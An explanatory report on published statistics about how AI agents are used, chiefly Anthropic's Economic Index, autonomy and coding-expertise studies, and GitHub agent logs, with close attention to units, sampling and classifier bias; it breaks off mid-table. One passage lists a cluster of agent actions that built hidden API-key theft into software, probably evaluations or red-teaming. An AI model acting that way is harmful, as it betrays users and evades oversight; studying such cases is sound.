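# Published statistics on how AI agents are used, and their biases

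## What is a statistic about agent use, and who is in a position to collect one?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, such as by running code, editing files, searching the web or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. Statistics on agent use cover which tasks people give agents, how long an agent works before it stops, how often a person steps in, and how much damage a wrong action could do. Most of the published figures come from the companies that sell the agents, mainly OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the agent Codex, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Academic and government researchers have added figures from public code, tool downloads and questionnaires.

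No one has a record of all agent use. Every figure counts one kind of event in one party's records, so it is of little use unless the reader knows what was counted and whose records they were.

### The units

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a monthly report leaves out the last day of the month, and to fix it. The agent lists the files in the project, opens two of them, runs the tests, changes a line and runs the tests again. Each of these six steps is a tool call, an action the agent takes through a tool. The agent then reports what it did and stops. Everything between the developer's message and that stop is one turn. The developer reads the change and asks for a test that covers leap years. The agent writes one and runs it, which adds a second turn with two more tool calls. The two turns form a session, a connected series of turns in one piece of work. Throughout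 the session, the model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. A company can count all the tokens or only those the model wrote, called output tokens. The same repair can therefore be counted as one session, two turns, eight tool calls or some thousands of tokens, depending on who does the counting.

Real sessions tend to be bigger. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions per prompt. *TraceDance* (2026), which describes a system for building agent tests from recorded sessions, reports averages of 52.4 tool calls and 5.8 human-written messages per Claude Code session. That is about nine tool calls per message, so the two sources roughly agree.

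The definitions are less settled than they look in the example. A turn begins with a message from a person, but those messages can be hard to identify in a log file, because the software around the model also sends it reminders, instructions and scheduled wake-ups, and records them under the same "user" heading. In the sessions used in *TraceDance*, people wrote 74.8% of the inputs to Claude Code but only 30.8% of the inputs to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. An analyst who assumed that people wrote every "user" message would count more than three times as many OpenClaw turns as people began.

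The word "session" causes more confusion. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent records from the code-hosting site GitHub, uses it for a single run of the agent, which other studies would call a turn, and calls the whole series a task. Its agents made an average of 45.6 tool calls per session, which should be compared with the figure of nine per turn, not with the 52.4 per session from *TraceDance*. A gap that large is plausible, because developers often hand a GitHub cloud agent a whole problem and leave it alone until it proposes a change to the code.

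Product names are only a rough guide to what counts as an agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) calls Codex agentic and ChatGPT conversational for brevity, but it also reports that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool in the week before June 11, 2026. At those rates, once ChatGPT turns outnumber Codex turns by more than about 2.75 to one, most of the tool-using turns across the two products take place in ChatGPT. OpenAI's traffic was probably well past that point, since fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the preceding 28 days.

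Tool use is an imperfect test of whether a system is an agent, since a chatbot that looks up a football score has used a tool. But Anthropic can see tool use in a request, whereas it mostly cannot see how a customer has built the software that sent the request. This helps to explain why Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) bases its definition of an agent on tool use.

### Who can see agent use

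The developer of a model sees the requests that reach it. When another company's software calls Claude through Anthropic's API, the interface through which such software sends requests to a model, Anthropic can see the tool call, the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. It cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so its autonomy study analysed each tool call in isolation. It also cannot see what happened after the action. The customer's software may only simulate the trade that Claude ordered, a person may check the email before it goes out, and what looks like credential theft may be a security test. The developer's data cover thousands of customers, but only their use of its own models. The API data in the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on the economic uses of Claude, are limited further to first-party traffic, which the June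 edition defines as requests that come directly to Anthropic and not through a cloud reseller (Anthropic, 2026).

The maker of an agent product is better placed to follow a task from start to finish. Anthropic can trace a Claude Code session from the first prompt to the last, including each interruption by the user, and OpenAI can do much the same for Codex. But each company learns only about its own product and the sort of people who choose it. The maker of the product may also not be the developer of the model. Nearly all the runs that Richards and colleagues collected belong to GitHub's own agent, Copilot, yet a Claude model powered 56.4% of them and an OpenAI GPT model 17.5% (the model is not recorded for a quarter). GitHub can see all of each run, while Anthropic can see at most the requests sent to Claude. Researchers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, have described 13.5 million Copilot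 conversations, though only in aggregate, and the search company Perplexity has published figures on its browser agent, Comet.

Routers are services that sit between customers and developers and pass requests on to many different models. A router can compare developers on equal terms, which no developer can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports that a study of traffic on OpenRouter, the best-known router, from May to November 2025 counted tokens and found that 58% of them were in programming. But a router has data only on the customers who chose to use it, and it locates them by billing address.

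A customer's own logs can show work that the other parties miss. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) draws on 27 Claude Code sessions that one employee ran at a large technology company, with about 3,000 tool calls. The requests went through the company's internal platform, and an open-weights model, one whose parameters anyone can download, answered most of them. A count of requests to Claude would miss most of this work, even though the employee was using Claude Code, an Anthropic product. Session lengths in such logs can also overstate working time. These sessions add up to about 410 hours, measured from first event to last, but the employee left sessions open across working days.

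An employer can also compare its agent records with its staff records. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the hours of interactive agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one, and they compare the spread of agents with output and hiring. A provider could not calculate such a ratio for a customer from API traffic alone. Anthropic is, however, a very untypical employer for this purpose.

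Some agent use is publicly visible. GitHub shows the runs of its cloud agents on public repositories (project folders that anyone can read), and Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 of these runs from 40,565 repositories, including failed runs. They could not collect runs on developers' own machines or anything in private repositories. Older collections are narrower. AIDev contains the code changes that agents proposed on GitHub, but not the work that led to them. SWE-chat contains full logs from 707 repositories, but the developers who contributed them had to install a logging tool and commit its records, which biases the collection towards work that succeeded.

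Stein used a different source of data, the tools made for agents. Many developers publish these tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein catalogued 177,436 of them and had download counts for 42,498. A download shows that a person or an automated set-up installed a tool, but not whether an agent ever called it.

The remaining method is to survey people, which can reveal motives, expectations and arrangements at work that logs don't record. For the June edition of the Index, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Stein cites a separate survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in operation. But respondents have to know what they are being asked about, and Stein notes that user surveys often fail to separate agents from ordinary use of a language model.

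Outsiders can work with public traces and surveys, but otherwise they depend on what companies release. There are small exceptions. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies through Anthropic Insights, its tool for analysing conversations in aggregate without people reading them.

### From use to published figure

Anthropic's autonomy study reports that software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of tool calls. Most readers would like to know its share of all agent actions everywhere, but no one can draw a sample from all of them. Anthropic could sample only tool calls made through its public API. The set of records from which a sample can be drawn is called the sampling frame, and this one excludes agents that run on other companies' models. Statisticians call the resulting error coverage error, and a larger sample does not reduce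 it.

Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from the sampling frame. In a simple random sample of that size, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points either way, so chance has little effect on the results. Anthropic reports a 95% confidence interval of under half a percentage point, which accounts only for random sampling error.

Selection error, which arises from how a sample is drawn, is harder to quantify. A random draw of tool calls gives an agent that makes a hundred calls a hundred times the weight of an agent that makes one, and long coding jobs are therefore overrepresented. In other studies, people select themselves. Johnston and colleagues estimated the difficulty of Codex tasks from an opt-in sample, 0.1% of the individual accounts whose owners had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The dates a sample covers also affect what it includes.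 The January edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) used a seven-day sample from November 2025, while the June edition samples conversations every day.

At this scale, the next step requires a classifier, here a language model that reads each record and assigns it a label or a score. In the autonomy study, Claude read each tool call in context and estimated, among other things, how risky it was and whether a person was involved. Classifiers can make one kind of mistake more often than another. When Anthropic's staff checked by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

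The next step is to group the labelled records. For its map of risky and autonomous actions, Anthropic clustered similar tool calls and left out any cluster below its aggregation minimum, the smallest number of calls or customers a cluster must contain to be reported. This introduces suppression error, meaning that uses limited to a handful of customers will not appear, however harmful they could be.

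The last step is release, when the publisher chooses which figures to print and in how much detail. Selective reporting can enter at this step. So can drift, which is a change in users, tasks, products or methods that makes an older figure misleading. The autonomy study appeared in February 2026 and describes late 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index page still listed its last update as June 26.

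### The main sources

The periods below are those of the data, which can end months before publication.

| Source | Period | Unit counted | Population | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autonomy study, API part | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Tool call | 998,481 random calls on the public API | Other developers' models |
| Anthropic, autonomy study, Claude Code part | September 2025 to early 2026 | Turn, session | Interactive Claude Code use | Headless use (runs that a script starts, with no person in the conversation) |
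| Anthropic, coding expertise study | October 2025 to April 2026 | Session | About 235,000 Claude Code users | Headless use |
| Anthropic, Economic Index, January | Seven days in November 2025 | Transcript | Claude.ai and first-party API | Traffic through cloud resellers |
| Anthropic, Economic Index, June | Spring 2026, sampled daily | Conversation or API transcript | Claude chat, the agent Cowork, first-party API; Claude Code in some figures | Traffic through cloud resellers |
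| Anthropic, Economic Index survey | Usage from mid-May to early June 2026 | Person | About 9,700 Claude users | People with fewer than five sessions |
| Johnston and colleagues | August 2025 to June 11, 2026, varying by figure | User, turn or output token | Individual and organizational accounts, OpenAI staff | Headless use, in the running-time figures |
| Comet study, as Stein summarises it | July to October 2025 | Query, user | Users of Perplexity's browser agent | All other products |
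| OpenRouter study, as Stein summarises it | May to November 2025 | Token | Requests through the router | Requests sent straight to a developer |
| Stein | November 2024 to February 2026 | Published tool, download | Public MCP tools | Private tools; actual tool calls |
| Richards and colleagues | May 11, 2025 to September 29, 2026 | Single run of an agent | Public GitHub repositories with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) | Local runs, private repositories |

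## What does the Anthropic Economic Index show about delegated work?

Anthropic has published six editions of its Economic Index since February 2025, the latest in June 2026. Anthropic publishes the series to show which jobs AI may change, and it began as a study of chat, so readers have to work out which of its figures apply to agents.

### How the Index classifies a conversation

Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations and has Claude answer set questions about each one, including which task it belongs to. The tasks come from O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation as a set of typical tasks. The repair of the monthly report in the earlier example would probably go under "modifying software to correct errors". This was the most common task in the January 2026 edition, which uses data from November 2025, and it made up 6% of conversations on the chat website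 Claude.ai and about a tenth of API records. Anthropic leaves out tasks with fewer than 15 conversations in the sample.

The Anthropic Economic Index assigns occupations based on the task, not the user's job, so a marketing manager who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet script adds to the count for computing.

Anthropic also classifies conversations by how the user and Claude worked together, using five categories grouped under two labels. In automation, the user wants a task completed and contributes little to it. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude or learns from it.

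| Mode | Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | Asks Claude to fix the monthly report |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Pastes in the error that the fix produced |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on the task together with Claude | Tries out several layouts for the report |
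| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks why date ranges often miss the last day |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for comments on their own work | Asks Claude to check a fix they wrote |

About 3% of Claude.ai conversations fit none of the five categories. Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart because the user comes back with comments in both, but the Index counts feedback loops as automation and task iteration as augmentation. A long job in which a developer corrects an agent several times could be counted as either.

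The first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index covered only chat. Anthropic (2025), in the notes to its public dataset, dates the first API data to September 15, 2025. Anthropic added this data because it reasoned that important technologies often spread through firms, which at first use them for a narrow set of tasks. The January 2026 edition added several measures, including two that matter for agents, autonomy (how far users leave decisions to Claude) and success (whether Claude, reading the transcript afterwards, judges that it completed the task). In June 2026, Anthropic added Cowork, its agent for office work, and compared some of the results with those for Claude Code.

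### Automation is a poor guide to agent use

In November 2025, 45% of Claude.ai conversations counted as automation and 52% as augmentation. In API traffic, about three-quarters of the records counted as automation, and 64% were directive. Anthropic attributes the difference to the programmatic nature of the API, which is surely part of the explanation. The records also differ in form, since a Claude.ai record can be a whole conversation, while an API record is only one request and its reply. A single exchange shows little back-and-forth, so Claude may label it directive even if it came from the middle of a long collaboration.

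A request can be fully automated without involving an agent, so the API figure is not the share of work that agents do. Anthropic's example is "Translate this paragraph into French". The user hands over the whole task, so it counts as automation, but Claude has few decisions to make, so autonomy is low. In the January data, API traffic was much more automated than Claude.ai traffic, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average.

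The API tasks were also smaller. Claude estimated that a person working alone would need 1.7 hours for the average API task, compared with 3.1 hours for the average task on Claude.ai. The office tasks in the API data included writing cold sales emails and sorting incoming mail into categories, which a business can automate with a fixed script and one call to a model per email.

The recorded work may look small partly because a long agent job reaches the API as many short requests. This had become a bigger problem by February 2026, when Claude Code made up a large share of the API sample. Anthropic's March edition reports that automation in the API data had "decreased sharply" and that augmentation had risen slightly. If both descriptions are right, more records must have fitted none of the five modes, which would suggest that labels made for chat suit agent traffic less well. The figure of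 three-quarters applies only to November 2025.

The success scores are hard to use for similar reasons. Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful but only 49% of API records. Anthropic suggests that conversations score higher because people can clarify what they want and correct mistakes as they go. But a single request from the middle of a job may also look like a failure because the job was not finished, so 49% is not a reliable estimate of agents' success rate.

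The March edition has two findings relevant to delegation. The first is that two kinds of API workflow at least doubled their share of the sample in three months. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was automated trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments, where a bad decision can lose money immediately.

Anthropic found that Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more than newer users and gave directive instructions much less often. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, by Claude's assessment, and the difference was still about 3 points among conversations on the same narrow task. Experienced users may have learned to stay involved, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before the sample began. Anthropic acknowledges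 the second possibility, and its data can't rule it out.

### Claude Code compared with chat and Cowork

The June edition is more useful for studying agents because it compares Claude Code, an agent product, with chat and Cowork, which Anthropic treats as a single group. A classifier rated how much autonomy Claude had in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code.

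Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of the autonomy gap, or roughly 0.25 points, to people leaving more of the decisions to Claude when they ask Claude Code for the same things. It attributes the remaining 0.12 points or so to people using Claude Code for different things, such as apps, which leave more to Claude's judgment than translations or calculations do. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output compared. For scripts and code snippets, the gap was 0.53 points.

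For example, people make similar requests for blog posts and articles in Claude Code as in chat or Cowork, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces one has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. Claude Code users may still have shaped the post by giving long instructions at the start or editing it afterwards in another program, since neither would add a second prompt.

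The gap may partly reflect differences in the models people use. Opus, the most capable class of Claude model in the comparison, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic looked only at conversations with Sonnet, a cheaper class, the gap shrank to 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

That seems right, but the comparison doesn't account for differences between users. People who write blog posts in a coding tool may delegate heavily in any tool they use. To separate the product's effect from the user's, Anthropic would need to compare the same people's behaviour in both products. The comparison could also be circular, because the classifier may treat a lack of human messages as a sign of autonomy.

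The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. It is about 9% of the scale's range, and no one can say what a third of a point means for decisions or risk. Because Cowork is itself an agent, grouping it with chat may make the gap smaller than it would be against chat alone. The figures support the claim that people delegate more in Claude Code, but they are weak evidence of how much more.

Delegating more does not always go with less human effort. In chat and Cowork, work conversations on tasks from higher-wage occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those on tasks from lower-wage occupations, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic suggests that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, AI looks more like a support for workers than a replacement. Types of output with more autonomy also tended to use more tokens (correlation 0.68). App-building conversations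 used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation.

### What people delegate to Cowork

For Cowork on its own, the best source is Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), which analyses 1.2 million sessions from May 11 to 31, 2026. They came from more than 600,000 organizations, so the average organization contributed about two. Instead of O*NET, the analysis uses a list of 20 categories of work, of which these were the largest:

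| Category | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure (running software systems) | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |

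The top category includes tasks such as combining scattered updates into one report, building checklists for new staff and reconciling spreadsheets. Together with content creation, it accounts for half the sessions. Anthropic calls this "the work around the work", meaning tasks that occur in many jobs but are rarely anyone's main responsibility.

The evidence for that description is weaker than the evidence for the shares. The classifier labelled the work but not the worker's job, so its labels don't show whether a task was central to that person's role. Reconciling spreadsheets may be a chore for a project manager, but it is a core part of many accounting jobs. The list also has no separate categories for finance, marketing or human resources, which Anthropic says is probably part of why business processes make up a third of the total.

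Anthropic collected up to a fixed number of sessions per hour, not a fixed percentage of them. Three weeks contain 504 hours, so 1.2 million sessions averages about 2,400 an hour. If the cap was near that figure, an hour with 5,000 sessions and an hour with 10,000 would contribute the same number to the sample, and a session in the busier hour would be half as likely to be included. The total therefore doesn't measure how widely people use Cowork, and the shares underweight what people do at peak times.

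The analysis is still useful evidence against the idea that agents mostly write code, because software development and infrastructure together made up under 16% of these sessions. But it covers only the kind of work, so it can't show how much of each task people handed over or whether they checked the result.

### A later study of scientists

Since the June edition, Anthropic's economics team has applied similar methods to one profession. *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), published in November, covers 207,000 research sessions. According to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the sessions date from August 2 to September 30, 2026, with 129,000 in chat and Cowork and 78,000 in Claude Code.

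| Research activity | Chat and Cowork sessions | Claude Code sessions | Researchers' working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data collection | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

Shares of sessions differ from shares of time, since one session might replace five minutes of work or five days. Still, the gap for data collection is large, and it is plausible because much data collection takes place in laboratories or in the field, where Claude Code is of little help. Computer scientists are also overrepresented, making up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounting for 32.7% of the Claude Code research sessions.

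The task people use an agent for most is not necessarily the most important one. Anthropic also surveyed scientists, who ranked ideas and data gathering higher in importance to research results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

### The Economic Index Survey

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched a monthly survey asking people how AI is changing their work and what they expect to happen next. Each month, Anthropic invites a small random group of Claude users with personal accounts at least two weeks old. People who have access to Claude only through an employer's account would therefore not receive an invitation.

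For the June edition, Anthropic linked each respondent's answers to between five and 20 of their sessions from chat, Cowork and Claude Code. The roughly 9,700 respondents differ considerably from the general workforce. About 30% work in computing occupations, compared with 4% of US employment, and 23% are managers, compared with 7%. The respondents live in many countries, so US employment is only a rough comparison. The Index counts tasks rather than job titles, and management tasks account for only 4% of Claude sessions, so managers evidently use Claude for a good deal besides management.

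Only 12% of the respondents are women, and they delegate less than the men. Among people in similar occupations, the share of sessions labelled as automation is 7.3 percentage points lower for women, and the share of sessions in Claude Code is 6.3 points lower. The imbalance makes delegation look somewhat more common than it would in a balanced sample. If half the respondents were women and nothing else changed, the average automation share would fall by just under 3 points (38% of 7.3).

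Respondents with a higher automation share, and those who do more of their sessions in Claude Code, tend to say that AI can already do more of their work. Anthropic found that these respondents were also more optimistic about AI's effect over the next year on all six aspects of work in the survey, including pay, job security and meaning. The association was strongest for pay and for the ability to find a new job. They were also more likely to think that AI was making their skills more valuable.

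Anthropic says that the survey does not represent the general population, that the people who complete it may differ from those who ignore it, and that leaving out infrequent users skews the sample further. It also accepts that enthusiasm for AI may lead people both to delegate more and to expect good results. The association between the two hardly changed when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude.ai, but that is a crude measure of enthusiasm because many recent users are enthusiasts too.

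The measure of delegation is also noisy for individuals. A person with five sessions can only have an automation share of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so one unusual session moves it by 20 points. Random noise usually weakens an association, so the true link between delegation and optimism may be stronger than the published one, though even a stronger link would not show that delegation causes optimism.

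In the survey, 68% of respondents said they learn more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic takes this as a sign that delegation is not hindering learning, but adds that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode even while someone reports learning more.

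## How much freedom do people give Claude-based agents?

Anthropic's Economic Index infers delegation from the text of conversations. Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy and its June study of coding expertise come closer to measuring delegation, because they also use Claude Code's records, such as how long it ran and how often the user stopped it.

In the February study, autonomy roughly means how much an agent works without human direction or oversight. Anthropic treats it as a feature of each deployment, so the same model can have a lot of autonomy in one product and little in another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly holds that developers can choose how much an agent does without its user, regardless of the agent's capabilities.

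The February study uses two sets of data. The first is the random sample of API tool calls described earlier, which shows what agents were doing, in which fields and with what apparent safeguards. Because Claude read the calls one at a time, this sample can't show how long an agent ran or how experienced the user was. The second set consists of whole Claude Code sessions, which show both, but only for one product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

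None of the main measures of autonomy appears in both the Claude Code and API halves of the study, so neither half can be used to check the other. Anthropic does sometimes use one half to interpret the other. For instance, it suggests that people supervise complex API tasks less closely partly because these tasks come from experienced users, who give Claude Code more independence. This is a guess, since Anthropic can't tell how experienced an API user is.

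### How long Claude Code runs

Anthropic timed each turn until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months studied. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

The growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. At four turns per session, about one session in 250 would include a turn that long, so most users would have noticed no change.

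The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that newcomers changed the mix of users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, a newsletter issue about the results, describes a rebound after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

A change in the mix of users can raise the figure as well as lower it. Suppose ordinary users never have a turn longer than 25 minutes, while one in every hundred turns by heavy users lasts more than 45 minutes. If heavy users account for 5% of all turns, one turn in 2,000 passes 45 minutes. If their share grows to 10%, one in 1,000 does, and the 99.9th percentile reaches 45 minutes even though nobody has changed how they work. Hacker News commenters discussing Anthropic's post sensibly suggested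 calculating the percentiles separately for each cohort of users. This could reveal a smaller or larger rise than the published one. Newcomers tend to give Claude less latitude, so the rise among established users may have been steeper.

Running time also depends on speed. Anthropic notes that its Fast Mode generates output 2.5 times as fast as regular Opus 4.6, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes in Fast Mode, with no loss of autonomy. Subagents, helper agents that work in parallel, also shorten turns. One Hacker News reader replied that the Claude models of the period ran at similar speeds. If so, speed matters less for this trend than for comparisons between companies.

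A long turn may also be mostly waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from companies and puts the 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes, including idle time. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that had waited over three hours for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and another that was only making a scheduled check every ten minutes. Jellyfish's median of one minute is not very informative because its method counts in whole minutes, with a minimum of one.

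*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent check, using the public logs described earlier. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. In three quite different groups of users, therefore, nearly all turns are short and a very small number last most of an hour or longer.

### Approving and interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to auto-approve, which lets it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

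Anthropic takes this as a sign of growing trust, though it adds that some users may just be changing a default that doesn't suit them. It may also be that the heaviest users were readier to switch off the prompts from the start. The sample includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. The curve pools everyone who reached a given level of experience, so it doesn't show how much any one person changed.

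Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. If interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one in a four-turn session would rise from 19% to 31%.

People who approve fewer actions interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that a user who approves every step can stop a mistake by refusing permission, whereas a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. If this is right, experienced users have replaced approval with active monitoring.

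Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this, because many have little to do with watching for errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

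Approving every action may not provide much oversight either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reviews earlier research on permission prompts and concludes that a prompt does not ensure that people understand the request or think through its consequences. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most of the developers studied found supervising agents demanding even when their workload fell. The paper hypothesizes that this strain leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand. If that is right, users who switch off the prompts may be giving up less oversight than the figures suggest.

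Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the abilities that good oversight requires, so an experienced user could interrupt often and still miss what matters. Their position paper has no data on Claude Code users, but Anthropic's data can't rule this out, because an interruption counts the same whether or not it came at the right moment.

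Interruptions are also a small part of how people correct agents. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in about 46%, usually by sending a correction or reporting a failure after the agent had stopped. People may let an agent finish a turn uninterrupted and still reject much of what it produces.

An agent can limit its own freedom by stopping to ask the user a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked less often than users interrupted it, in only about 3% of turns. The two studies may have counted different things. Of the stops Anthropic analysed, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and a narrower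 definition of a clarifying question might exclude many of these. The studies also covered different developers, so it is unclear how often Claude asks in general.

### What the API calls show

Outside software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the API tool calls, no field came to more than a few percentage points. The smaller fields included business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce. Anthropic's other main findings rest on Claude's reading of each call:

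| Claude's judgment | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement | 80% |
| A person is involved in some way | 73% |
| The action is irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Even before any correction for labelling errors, 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 actions.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude's mistakes were mostly reports of involvement where there was none. A request can contain the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a website comment that the agent is screening. If one in ten of the "human involved" labels were wrong and every other label were right, the true share would be about 66%, not 73%.

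The bound applies only to human involvement visible to Claude in the request. People may also check an agent's work outside the API, so the true share of actions that a person oversees at some stage could be above 73%, even though Claude overcounts the involvement it can see.

Human involvement was lower on harder tasks. Claude reported it for 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic's main explanation is that approving each step becomes tiresome when there are hundreds. But the real gap would be smaller than 20 percentage points if Claude's false reports of human involvement come mainly from simple tasks, such as screening comments.

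### Some of the risky actions were probably tests

Claude also scored each action for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores within clusters of similar actions. The scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. These are some of the clusters that Anthropic published as extreme cases:

| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
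| Building hidden ways to steal API keys into software, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium metal and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit without supervision | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the first cluster were evaluations, in which someone tests how a model behaves in an invented situation. Companies and researchers can run such tests through the same API that businesses use. The tester's software gives Claude a set of tools and a story, then answers each tool call with a made-up result. To Anthropic, the simulated theft of a key looks much like a real one. Another cluster on Anthropic's list refers openly to red-teaming, the practice of simulating attacks to find weaknesses.

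Tests can therefore make real use look more dangerous than it is. Discarding everything that resembles a test would make real use look safer than it is, because a real attacker can tell Claude that an attack is only an exercise. Tests could also distort the figure for human involvement, since many contain messages from a scripted "user" that Claude might mistake for a person. Anthropic's labels don't separate tests from real work, so no one can subtract the tests from the totals.

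### Who makes the decisions

For the June study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Anthropic asked who had made the choices instead of timing the agent.

A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled each one as planning (what to do and what counts as finished) or execution (how to do it). It then attributed each decision to Claude or the user. In the earlier monthly report example, the developer made the planning decisions to have the error fixed and to add a test for leap years, and Claude made the execution decisions about which files to open and which line to change.

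On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That fairly summarizes the averages, although Claude made nearly a third of the planning decisions.

The percentages depend on what the classifier counts as a decision. Every decision on its list has the same weight, so choosing a file name could count as much as choosing a database. Credit can also be hard to assign, because the user may make a decision by picking between two approaches that Claude proposed.

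The number of actions per turn somewhat supports the split. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

### What the user's expertise adds

Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. An accountant who has never programmed can rate as an expert if they know exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce.

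Experts got more work out of each prompt. A prompt in a typical novice session led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. But experts also tend to do different kinds of work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, far less than the unadjusted gaps of 140% and over 400%.

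Anthropic counts a session as a "judged success" if a classifier rated the user's goal as achieved, based on the transcript. A "verified success" also requires at least one hard signal, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to the project's code) or the user's explicit confirmation. A session is "in trouble" if it has clear evidence that something went wrong, such as a failed test or a frustrated user. The results below exclude sessions with no clear goal and adjust for differences in the work and the users.

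| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
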